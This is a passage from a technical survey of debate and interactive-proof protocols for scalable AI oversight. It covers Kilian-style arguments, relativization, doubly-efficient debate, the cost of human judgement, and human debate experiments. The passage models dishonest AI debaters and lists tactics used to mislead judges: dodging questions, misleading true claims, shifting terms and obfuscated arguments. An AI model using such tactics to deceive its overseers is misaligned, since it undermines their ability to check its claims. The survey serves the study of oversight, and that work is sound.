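All the claims on the ladder have an exact meaning, and an opponent can refute a false proof of one by pointing to a faulty step. But many of the questions on which people would most want an AI's advice are forecasts, such as whether a new tax or the release of the next AI system would do more good than harm. An exact answer would require simulating the world, including the AI systems in it, and there may be no faster way to get it than waiting to see what happens. According to this objection, a debate about a forecast has no feasible computation to check, however able the debaters are.

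The objection shows that debate can't prove a forecast true. The best reply is that overseeing an AI doesn't require such proof. Barnes and Christiano want a method that gets a model to tell its supervisor everything it knows, including any expected consequences that led it to recommend a plan. They are concerned with models that know people would reject a plan's consequences, not with models that make honest mistakes. For example, if an AI recommends closing a hospital and expects deaths in the area to rise, the debate has to reveal that expectation but doesn't have to establish whether deaths will rise. The model formed the expectation with a feasible amount of computation, even though nobody can compute what will actually happen.

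Debaters can state such expectations as probabilities, but the rules then have to reward accuracy, not just winning. Suppose an event has a 98% probability, which the honest debater reports, while the dishonest debater claims 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

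The reply still leaves a large gap, because much of a model's ability to predict the future probably comes from patterns in data. Someone who has seen thousands of similar cases may forecast well without being able to give an argument that a judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano think debate probably works badly for this kind of knowledge and is better suited to step-by-step reasoning. For knowledge learned from patterns, they point to imitative generalisation, a separate proposal for turning what a model has learned from data into assumptions that people can read and judge.

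## Human judgement as a black box, and proofs with a single prover

Provers that run in polynomial time can still save the judge a great deal of work. Suppose a company runs a calculation of a trillion steps for a customer who can run only a few million. The customer wants to check the result without trusting the company. Theorists call this problem delegating a computation. A protocol for it is doubly-efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the prover. For many computations, a single prover is enough, without an opponent, as long as the judge knows exactly what every step does. The judge doesn't know this when one of the steps is to ask a person.

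### Delegating a fully specified computation

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for computations written as circuits. A circuit consists of layers of gates, and each gate computes "and", "or" or "not" from values in the layer below. The circuit's depth is the number of layers. Many processors can share the computation of a shallow circuit, because all the gates in one layer can work at once.

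The judge starts from the claimed output and works back to the input:

1. The gate values in each layer form a table, which the prover extends to a polynomial, as in the proof that MIP = NEXP.
2. Each gate depends on at most two gates in the layer below. The value of one layer's polynomial at any point is therefore a sum over pairs of gates in the next layer down, and the judge runs the sum-check protocol on that sum.
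3. The sum-check leaves two claims about the lower layer's polynomial, at two random points. The judge draws a line through the points and merges the claims into one.
4. After the last layer, the remaining claim is about the input, which the judge can read and check without help.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 layers of about a billion gates each. The prover has to compute about a trillion gate values. Labelling a gate within its layer takes 30 bits, so a sum over pairs of gates has 60 variables, and the judge needs about 60 short rounds for each layer. In total, the judge needs about 60,000 rounds and one pass over the input.

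*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the general theorem. For an input of length n and a circuit with D layers, the judge's time grows roughly in proportion to n + D, and the honest prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates. With σ parallel repetitions, even a prover with unlimited computing power gets a false claim accepted with probability at most 2^-σ. The circuit's wiring must follow a simple rule, because otherwise the judge would have to read the whole circuit to know how the gates connect.

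This does not help when each of a trillion steps needs the result of the one before, because the circuit then has about a trillion layers. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a protocol for long calculations that use little memory. The prover lists the contents of the memory at checkpoints during the calculation. It then proves all the stretches between checkpoints correct in one batch, which takes the judge much less work than checking them one by one. The protocol needs only a fixed number of rounds, and the judge's time is nearly proportional to n. But the judge has to read the checkpoints, so the memory can't be larger than a small power of n.

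A fast judge can check only claims that can be settled with limited memory, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The game-tree search that keeps single-prover proofs inside PSPACE needs memory of at most about the square of the judge's running time. An algorithm with about n² cells of memory could therefore settle any claim that a judge can check in about n steps. That judge could not check a calculation that takes n^10 steps and cannot be done with fewer than n^4 cells of memory, whatever the rules of the protocol. Theorists expect that such calculations exist but have not proved it.

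### Limiting the cheater

Debaters with limited computing power can establish fewer claims than perfect ones, because the honest side is weaker. Limiting the cheating side has the opposite effect. An argument system only has to be sound against cheaters that run in polynomial time. Any proof that works against unlimited cheaters also works against these, and Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that the weaker requirement has large benefits.

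His protocol relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. Many texts must share the same string, but if the function is collision-resistant, nobody can feasibly find two that do.

1. The prover writes out the evidence for its claim, such as the full transcript of a calculation, and re-encodes it as a longer text called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. If the claim is false, every such text has errors in so many places that a judge who reads a few random symbols will probably notice.
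2. The prover hashes the symbols in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string is left. This structure is a hash tree. The prover sends the last string, called the root.
3. The judge names a few random positions in the text.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, each with the hashes that connect it to the root. For a text of a billion symbols, that is 30 hashes per symbol. The judge recomputes the root to confirm that the symbols belong to the text that the prover committed to.

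Without the root, the prover could wait for the judge's questions and then invent suitable symbols. Once the root is fixed, changing a symbol would require two texts with the same hash.

If collision-resistant hash functions exist, this works for every claim in NP, as long as the prover holds the certificate. The length of the exchange depends on the chosen level of security and hardly at all on the length of the certificate. The transcript of a polynomial-time calculation can serve as its certificate, so the calculation's depth and memory use no longer matter to the judge. The memory limit does not apply because the game-tree search assumes a perfect prover. Such a prover could find two texts with the same hash and win with a false claim, so the search would no longer separate true claims from false ones.

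The judge now depends on the unproved assumption that the hash function is hard to break, which is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. An AI system that could break the hash function could make the judge accept any claim, including false ones. This assumption is still much weaker than assuming optimal play, and engineers already rely on it in descendants of Kilian's protocol, which Chen and colleagues note are widely used.

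### Asking a person at a point that does not exist

All these protocols need an exact description of every step. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to write long legal contracts. To reward good contracts, a developer needs to know whether every passage is right, but having a person read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback would be too expensive. The developer can write down the overall procedure, but one part of it is "ask a lawyer whether this passage is acceptable", and nobody can write the lawyer's judgement as a circuit. The theory therefore treats the lawyer as an oracle that both the judge and the prover may query.

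A contract with four passages, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows where the algebra fails. The oracle answers 1 for a bad passage and 0 for a good one. If only passage 01 is bad, the matching polynomial is (1 − x1)x2. To count the bad passages by sum-check, the judge must finally evaluate this polynomial at a random point, say x1 = 40 and x2 = 7. The value there is (1 − 40) · 7 = −273, or 30 modulo 101.

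A judge who had the formula could compute this value quickly, but a judge who has only the lawyer can't, because there is no passage numbered (40, 7) to ask the lawyer about. The value depends on the lawyer's answers about all four real passages. If passage 11 were bad as well, the polynomial would be x2 and the value would be 7 instead of 30. To compute the value, the judge would have to ask about every passage, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save. The prover can ask about all of them and report the value, but the judge can't check it.

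If the judge did have answers at these extra points, one prover would be enough again. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) recalls a known theorem that shows this for any oracle. If the judge can also query a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on all real questions, a single prover can convince the judge of every claim in PSPACE, including claims that involve the oracle.

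### What one prover cannot do with a black box

Theorists have used a random oracle to test whether a cleverer protocol could avoid the algebra. The oracle answers each yes-or-no question with a coin toss that is made once and then fixed. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that, with probability 1 over those coin tosses, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE when everyone has the oracle.

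The proof uses the claim that the oracle says "yes" to an odd number of the 2^n questions of length n. An algorithm with little memory can check this by asking every question and keeping count. Suppose a judge who can ask a million questions accepts true claims of this kind with probability above 2/3. When n = 100, the probability that the judge asks a given question is less than 10^-24 on average. Flipping the oracle's answer to a question that the judge almost never asks changes the count from odd to even, so the claim becomes false. But a prover who behaves as before still convinces the judge with probability close to 2/3, far above the 1/3 that soundness allows.

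Chang and colleagues also proved that IP does not contain coNP for almost all oracles, so a single prover may be unable to show that a large collection contains nothing bad if the oracle defines "bad". Questioning several provers separately has the same problem, because MIP is smaller than NEXP for almost all oracles.

They also found a version of the one-prover game that reaches PSPACE with every oracle. Here the judge must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, but the two probabilities can be arbitrarily close. The game uses the same halving as debate, except that the judge tosses a coin to choose which half to examine instead of relying on Bob. If the claim is false, the tosses lead to the error after 100 halvings with probability at least 2^-100, and the judge then finds it by checking one step, asking the oracle if necessary. A second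 debater who plays well raises this chance from about one in 10^30 to near certainty, without any algebra.

The theorem of Chang and colleagues leaves room for smaller savings. A judge might not need to settle all of PSPACE, and would be glad to check a million-question computation with a thousand questions. Chiesa and Liu ruled this out too for a random oracle. They gave the judge a written proof of any length, from which it can read whichever symbols it likes. Their results cover two kinds of claim:

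- For any time limit t, some computation of t steps with oracle questions has no proof that a judge can check in o(t) steps, meaning a number of steps that becomes a vanishing fraction of t as t grows.
- Some claims have certificates that take t steps to check, but no proof of which the judge can read only o(t) symbols, even if the judge may take any polynomial number of steps in t.

Both statements carry over to interactive proofs. In effect, the judge cannot do substantially better than repeating the computation or reading the certificate.

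These theorems allow cheaters unlimited computing power, so an argument system like Kilian's might still have worked. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules this out ("ROM" stands for the random oracle model). Some computation of t steps has no argument system in which the judge asks the oracle only o(t) questions. Some claims with certificates that take t steps to check have no argument system in which the prover sends only o(t) symbols. Both results hold for any number of rounds, even if the cheater is limited to polynomial time.

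Their argument starts from a true claim that depends on many answers and changes one that the judge is unlikely to ask about, so that the claim becomes false. A cheating prover then runs the honest prover's program but gives it the old answer in that one place, so it sends exactly the messages an honest prover would have sent before the change. A judge who doesn't ask about that answer can't tell the difference. Since the cheater does no more work than an honest prover, limiting its computing power does not stop it.

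All of these proofs rest on the fact that if a result depends on every answer, the judge has to check every answer. Suppose the prover claims that the lawyer would accept all 10,000 passages of a contract. If one passage is bad, a judge who can ask the lawyer 100 questions will catch the lie about 1% of the time. An opponent who knows which passage is bad can name it, and the judge then needs only one question.

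A random oracle is an extreme case, though, because its answers follow no pattern. Seeing 100 of them doesn't help predict the next, whereas a lawyer who rejects one clause will usually reject a similar one. Chiesa and Liu suggest that if a judge could learn an oracle from a few questions, it could simulate the oracle and use the ordinary protocols. They also proved that the result about certificates still holds for random polynomials of low degree, so some structure is not always enough. The theorems show that no protocol works for every oracle, so they leave open whether one could work for people.

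### Must a result relativize to matter?

In June 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The judge in AI safety is a person, who can answer questions but whose judgement can't be rewritten as a polynomial. A theorem that fails when everyone has access to the same black box therefore probably also fails when that black box is human judgement. The rule changes what each complexity class requires.

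| Class | If every step is fully specified | If human judgement is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing debaters who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who share entanglement | Two competing debaters with pointers into memory of any size |

Every protocol in the middle column relies on algebra over a finite field. Those in the last column still work when the oracle is a black box, because they end with the judge asking it an ordinary question. But the judge has to trust that the two sides really compete and that the honest one finds the error.

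Irving and Marshall attach several caveats to the rule. They do not define exactly what a non-relativizing result is. They accept that somebody may find a use for one that breaks the rule, and they would welcome this because non-relativizing methods are often more powerful. They also restrict the rule to cases where something like a person does the judging. If a computer can check the answer completely, as with a formal mathematical proof, other techniques are available.

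They also regard relativizing as necessary but not sufficient. Giving everyone the same oracle represents the judge's intuition and its limits, but not what the AI systems may be unable to work out. A debate can also fail because the honest side cannot find a flaw.

The rule works well as a filter. It explains why the famous theorem IP = PSPACE, which needs only one prover, has had less influence on AI safety than the much simpler result about debate. But a theorem fails to relativize if it fails for even one oracle, so it might still hold when the oracle is human judgement.

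### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues looked for such exceptions. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, the right incentives for them to argue, and honesty from at least one of them. They accept that no single-prover protocol works for all computations with an oracle, but they describe two conditions under which one does work.

Their first condition is that the computation tolerates some wrong answers. A computation is ε-robust if, on every input, its result stays the same when anyone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. A changed answer may lead the computation to make different queries later, but the answers to those queries count as changes only if someone alters them too.

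Suppose a computation asks a million questions and tolerates 1% wrong answers. The protocol built on a hash tree then runs as follows:

1. The judge picks a hash function at random from a suitable family.
2. The prover runs the whole computation, lists the million questions with their answers, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and accepts if it receives these answers. This step needs no human judgement, because it takes the answers as given.
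4. The judge picks 200 entries at random. The prover reveals them, with the hashes that tie them to the root.
5. The judge puts these 200 questions to the person and accepts if every answer matches.

If the claim is false, more than 1% of the answers in the list must be wrong. If 1% or fewer were wrong, the computation would have correctly rejected the claim. Each spot check therefore misses a wrong answer with probability below 0.99, and all 200 miss with probability below 0.99^200, or about 13.4%. The paper's general rule is to make 2/ε checks, which bounds the chance of a miss by 1/e², or about 13.5%. A false claim passes five runs in a row, with 1,000 questions in total, less than once in 20,000 attempts. These figures leave out the tiny chance that the prover breaks the hash function.

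The number of checks depends on the tolerance, not the length of the computation. A computation with a billion questions and the same 1% tolerance would also need 200 checks per run.

The second condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, has the prover reveal the values of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle whether the revealed answer fits the revealed question. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so one question to the oracle is enough.

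Chen and colleagues give four protocols, two of which are sound even against cheaters with unlimited computing power. The chance of accepting a false claim is again at most 2^-σ, and the figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Cheating prover | Questions the judge asks the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | σ/ε |
| ε-robust, questions asked in d stages that depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σd/ε |
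| ε-robust | Polynomial time | 1/ε |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial time | 1 |

The first two protocols do not require much more of the person, but they need more computation from the judge's computer. Its running time grows with the product of the circuit's depth and the number of wrong answers the computation tolerates. In the example of a million questions, this product is 10,000 times the depth.

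### Does human judgement meet the conditions?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few answers changed is not very useful. If a task is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy helps against honest mistakes but does little to make a task robust in the sense the theorem needs. If 201 lawyers judge each of the contract's 10,000 passages, the computation uses 2,010,000 answers. Even if the lawyers always agree, a liar can make a bad passage count as good by changing 101 answers, which is 0.005% of the total. With a tolerance that low, the judge would need about 40,000 spot checks, four times the number of questions needed to ask one lawyer about every passage. Asking more lawyers doesn't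 help, because the answers about one passage are still one ten-thousandth of the total. Chen and colleagues leave open whether redundancy can be turned into a formal guarantee, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

The claims that matter most for safety tend to be fragile in this way. A single exception is enough to make "no passage is harmful" or "no input triggers a bad output" false. Claims about averages are much more robust. If reviewers approve of 95% of an AI's replies to customers, changing 1% of their answers can't bring the figure below 90%. But a judge who only wants an average can estimate it by sampling replies, without a prover. The protocol is useful between these extremes, when many judgements affect the course of a long computation and no small group of them decides the result. An example might be a search through thousands of scientific papers, where a reviewer's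 opinion of each paper affects which ones are examined next.

The theorem also lets the prover consult the oracle as often as the computation requires. If the oracle is a person, that person would have to answer a million questions before the judge asked its 200, and the saving would disappear. In practice, the AI would have to predict the person's answers. An honest AI whose predictions are right 99.5% of the time would pass all 200 checks in only 37% of runs, although its list is well within the tolerance.

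The judge could allow for this by checking more entries, say 2,000, and accepting a few mismatches, say up to eight. An AI with 0.1% wrong predictions then fails less than once in 4,000 runs, while a list with more than 1% wrong answers passes at most about once in 500 runs. This variant is not in the paper, but its soundness follows from the same argument. It still assumes that the person is consistent. If a lawyer gives a different answer one time in 20 when asked again, even a perfect record of the earlier answers will show 5% mismatches, and the judge can't tell it from a list with deliberately false answers.

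The low-degree condition is much less plausible for people, because the judge asks its one question at a random point of the field, where the lawyer has no answer. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, including the web. Any table of data can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing the extension at a random point generally requires reading the whole table. The judge would need a host it trusts to do this correctly. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner had already published a similar result in 2022. In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, they built short arguments for computations that query a random low-degree polynomial. Chiesa and Liu's theorem rules out efficient PCPs for the same kind of oracle, so this is another case in which limiting the cheater makes more claims checkable.

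A developer could also train a model to imitate the lawyer. The model is a program with known steps, so Kilian's protocol applies to it directly, without an oracle. But the proof would establish only what the model would output. A deceptive prover would look for passages on which the model is wrong, and the cryptography would not protect against that.

Even a robust task must be one that people can describe, because in all these protocols the judge starts with the procedure and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks for which nobody can write down the procedure. Such tasks include much of the work that people would most like to hand to an AI.

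## Debate in which the honest side is efficient

An opponent can show the judge a single wrong answer that a lone prover could easily hide. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how much computation and human judgment debate requires when the honest debater has limited computing power. In their simplest protocols, the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power while using only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, and the judge asks people about a single step.

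### Three costs

Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by three numbers: the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge puts to people. The protocol settles a problem if it meets two conditions:

- If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice who keeps to her time limit wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does and however much he computes.
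- If the right answer is "no", and Bob is honest and keeps to his time limit, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does and however much she computes.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. As with a single prover, the protocol is doubly efficient if the honest side runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work. Ideally, the number of questions people must answer does not grow with the length of the task.

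The 2018 theorem on debate sets no limit on the honest debater's computation. The conference version of the paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), points out that the theorem therefore allows rules under which the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution. The new definition rules this out by limiting the honest debater's computation. Since it doesn't limit the dishonest debater, it also makes precise the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

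Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AI systems. These protocols partly answer that objection, because an honest debater can beat a liar that has much more computing power. But the honest debater has to predict how people would answer, because only the judge asks real people. Training uses only as many human answers as the judge requests. After training, the debates run without people, and the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

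The main theorems give the following resource bounds, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the task, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of one question to a person. K measures how sharply the result depends on small changes in people's answers.

| Theorem | What the judge can settle | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
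| 5.1 | The result of a task, by halving | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
| 5.3 | The result of a task, from a transcript | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| 6.2 | The same, when people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| 7.1 | Whether some solution passes a T-step check | T | l log T | At most 1 |

The factor log T is small. It comes mostly from writing down a step's number, which takes 20 binary digits for a task of a million steps and 40 for a task of a trillion.

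### Halving a long calculation

Suppose a company wants the total of the expense claims that a reasonable manager would approve. There are 2^20 claims, about a million, and only a person can judge which are reasonable. Alice says the total is £50 million, and Bob says this is wrong.

The debate uses the same halving as the one about prime numbers, but Alice states configurations instead of counts. A configuration is everything a computer would need to continue from a certain point, which here is the place in the list and the running total. Alice might say that the running total after 524,288 claims is £24 million, and Bob then says which half contains an error. After 20 rounds, one step is left. If that step added a £900 dinner to the total, the judge asks a person whether a reasonable manager would approve the dinner, and Alice wins if the answer is yes.

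If Alice's total is false, Bob finds the error by running each half from the starting configuration Alice gave for it. Each round covers half as many steps as the one before, so his work over the whole debate adds up to about two full runs of the calculation, while Alice needs only one.

In the debate, the judge reads only about 20 configurations and checks one step. In the single-prover protocol that Reingold and his colleagues designed for calculations with little memory, the judge's time grows with the square of the memory used, and nobody knows whether a single-prover protocol could take the judge less time.

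### Pointing to one step in a transcript

Reading 20 running totals is easy, but some tasks have much larger configurations. If an AI is revising a long contract, each configuration includes the whole draft, and the judge would have to read it about 20 times. Cross-examination, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, also lets the judge read selected parts of what a debater has written. This allows a simpler protocol:

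1. Alice writes out the full transcript of the task. Wherever the instructions call for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one step in her transcript must be wrong. Bob finds a wrong step by doing the task himself and comparing his steps with hers. The judge must be able to confirm that Bob has correctly named the earlier entries that the step depends on. This is easy if the instructions fix them in advance, as in "combine the answers to steps 12 and 40".

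The judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the task uses, so checking even a very long legal document takes only one question to a lawyer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same work, uses Robert Moses to show how much damage a few words in such a document can do. Moses held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State, and the legislators who passed them did not notice how much power a few key phrases gave him. A debate would add a lawyer as skilled as Moses whose job was to find those phrases.

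### When people's answers vary

People disagree, so a more realistic theory treats each human answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. A dishonest Alice can exploit this in the transcript protocol. If half of all lawyers would accept a clause, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" is an error, so Alice can write whichever suits her. With 100 such clauses, she can choose all 100 answers.

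To prevent this, the debaters toss a coin together for each answer. They go through the task in order, and at each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the transcript records "yes", and otherwise "no".
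3. Bob may challenge Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people, and the debate ends. Alice wins if the share of people who say "yes" is close enough to her figure.

If Bob never challenges, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.75 and the copies pick 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the transcript records "yes". If either copy picks its number evenly at random, the result is evenly random too, and the other debater can't influence it. A dishonest Bob could challenge after an unlucky toss, but the judge checks only the probability, so Bob will almost certainly lose if Alice stated it correctly.

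Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's instructions are to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a group of raters whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if about three quarters say yes.

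### Small errors that add up

A dishonest Alice can still change each probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. In a task of a million steps, these changes could add up and reverse the result. Theorem 6.2 therefore requires the task to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the task ends in "yes" changes by at most K times δ.

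Averaging easily meets this condition. Suppose a task picks one of 1,000 reviewers at random and reports that reviewer's answer. If each reviewer's probability of saying "yes" rises by 0.1 percentage points, the probability that the task reports "yes" also rises by 0.1 percentage points, so K is 1.

The conference version contrasts taking an average with asking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Suppose that 1,000 reviewers are all certain of their answers, and then each has a 0.1% chance of answering wrongly. The odd-or-even result will be right only about 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. K is about 1,000 in this case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a result means little anyway, because it would be unreliable even if real people answered every question.

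That is convincing for odd and even counts, but people do care about claims like "no passage of this contract is harmful", which can be nearly as fragile. With 10,000 passages, a small rise in each passage's chance of a false alarm raises the chance of at least one false alarm by up to 10,000 times as much, so K is about 10,000. When answers never vary, the same claim takes only one question to check.

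Redundancy solves much of this problem, although it did little for single-prover proofs. Suppose the instructions call for the majority view of 101 lawyers on each passage, and each lawyer raises a false alarm about a good passage 10% of the time. That individual rate would have to rise above 30% before a false alarm for the whole contract became likely, and K falls to about 4. This calculation is not in the paper. Redundancy helps here because the condition limits how far each probability moves, whereas the single-prover condition limits how many answers a liar changes. The extra lawyers don't directly add to the judge's work, since the debaters predict their answers. But if lawyers are evenly split on a passage, a small change in their views can still reverse the majority.

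### How many people the judge must ask

When Bob makes a challenge, the judge collects 192 · d² · log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K (rounded up) and the logarithm is natural. For K = 1:

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The judge needs about 20 million answers to settle one step, which is about 38 years of continuous work at a minute per answer. For K = 10, the judge needs about 2 billion answers.

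The number is so large because the proof requires great precision. With d = 150K, all of Alice's undetected changes together can shift the final probability by at most 1/150. To enforce this when K = 1, the judge must reject any stated probability that differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more. Halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples, so the number grows with K².

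With these constants, the protocol saves human effort only on very large tasks. If a task with K = 1 contains a million questions, asking real people all of them takes a million answers, while the judge needs about 20 million after a single challenge. Theorem 6.2 also guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5. To be right 99% of the time, the judge may have to hold about 130 debates and take the majority verdict.

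Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that make the proof work, without trying to keep the number of samples low. Their argument also works with d = 30K if Hoeffding's inequality, which is standard and sharper, replaces the one they used. A true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time and a false one wins less than 43% of the time, but the judge needs only about 130,000 answers for K = 1. This figure is also a new calculation, and a more careful proof could probably lower it further, though the number of answers would still grow with K².

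A version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean constants. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step. In the Lean version, an outside source tosses the coin, and Bob has to accept or challenge Alice's probability before the toss. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the correctness of the protocol and counts only questions to the oracle as time. It measures K separately for each claim, which makes the theorem slightly stronger because one fragile claim doesn't raise K for the others.

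The precision also requires more computation from the honest debaters. In the proof, they estimate each probability by sampling their own predictions of human answers. With the paper's constants and K = 1, they make about 80 million predictions per step in a task of a million steps. A model that could state an accurate probability directly would not need this sampling.

### Claims with an argument that a person could check

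In all the protocols so far, somebody has written the instructions beforehand. In Theorem 7.1, Alice proposes a solution herself, and the instructions only have to describe how to check it. For example, a researcher could ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and tell the AI to plan a review, justify the plan and carry it out. The solution is then the plan and its justification. To check it, a person would go through every step of the justification and then follow the plan. Alice writes out a transcript of this whole check, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong.

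Alice's time limit covers the debate but not her search for the solution, which may take much longer. Bob doesn't need a solution of his own, because if the claim is false, every proposed solution fails the check. He can run the check and find an error in Alice's transcript. The theorem gives the honest debaters' time as T, but its proof uses the transcript protocol, which takes T log T.

The protocol can therefore settle every claim that has a polynomial-length argument a person could check in full, given enough time. Without human judgement, this class would be NP. If people's answers vary, Theorem 7.2 extends this result to the counterpart of MA, with the resource requirements of Theorem 6.2. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a judge can trust only what the honest debaters can verify. Doubly-efficient debate stays within that limit but brings the judge close to it with very little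 human effort when K is small.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim similarly, as giving a model the same training incentives it would have if human judgement were unlimited. So if careful people would accept a false step, the judge in the debate will accept it too.

### Accurate predictions and very long arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate how well debaters can predict people. In the transcript protocol, one wrong prediction is enough for an honest Alice to lose. If she predicts each answer correctly 99.9% of the time, a transcript with a million human answers will contain about 1,000 mistakes, and a dishonest Bob has to find only one. Even with an error rate of one in a million, she would produce a flawless transcript only 37% of the time. The version for varying answers tolerates some error, but when K = 1 the proof still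 requires an honest debater's probabilities to be within about 0.1 percentage points of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could work with debaters whose predictions are only roughly right.

The other limitation is that Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. It may seem impossible to write some AI reasoning this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, a conjecture that a standard model of a computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, the AI's reasoning should have a version that people can check, at most polynomially longer than the original.

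This reply helps in theory more than in practice. If the length of the checkable version is the cube of the original's, 10,000 steps of AI reasoning become a trillion. A model may also have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes only a few steps to apply, while an argument that the shortcut works might be as long as the data. The honest debater would run in polynomial time, but the argument would still be too long to write out in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore look for a protocol in which nobody has to write out the whole argument.

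## Experiments with human and AI debaters

No finite experiment can test whether debate settles every problem in PSPACE, because the class covers questions of every length. Experiments can test assumptions that must hold for the theorems to be useful in practice. Two such assumptions are that refuting a falsehood takes less effort than telling it convincingly, and that judges decide better with a debate than without one. Recent experiments also test whether training a model to debate makes its answers more accurate.

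### Debates between people

For the human debates that led to cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues took most questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual understanding but little mathematics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and the judge understood less physics than either. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

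At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but debates still failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then changed the rules each time the dishonest side found a way to win. Barnes and Christiano list the main changes.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
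|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each side makes a few short claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | The debaters may argue about which answer the claims support |
| Shifted the meaning of a term | Cross-examination |
| Raised the same question again and again | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |

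Human debaters can't be copied for cross-examination, so one version of the rules used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The researchers accepted as judges only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but not experts.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

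None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly find the flaw. It has many steps, and nearly all of them are correct.

Factoring is a simple example. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number with exactly two prime factors, which nobody has found, though a quick test shows that the number is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 intervals and claims, separately for each interval, that it contains no factor. The smaller factor lies in one of the intervals, so 999 of these claims are true and one is false. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always pick the right interval could factor the number in about 100 picks, by dividing the chosen interval into 1,000 parts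 each time and picking again.

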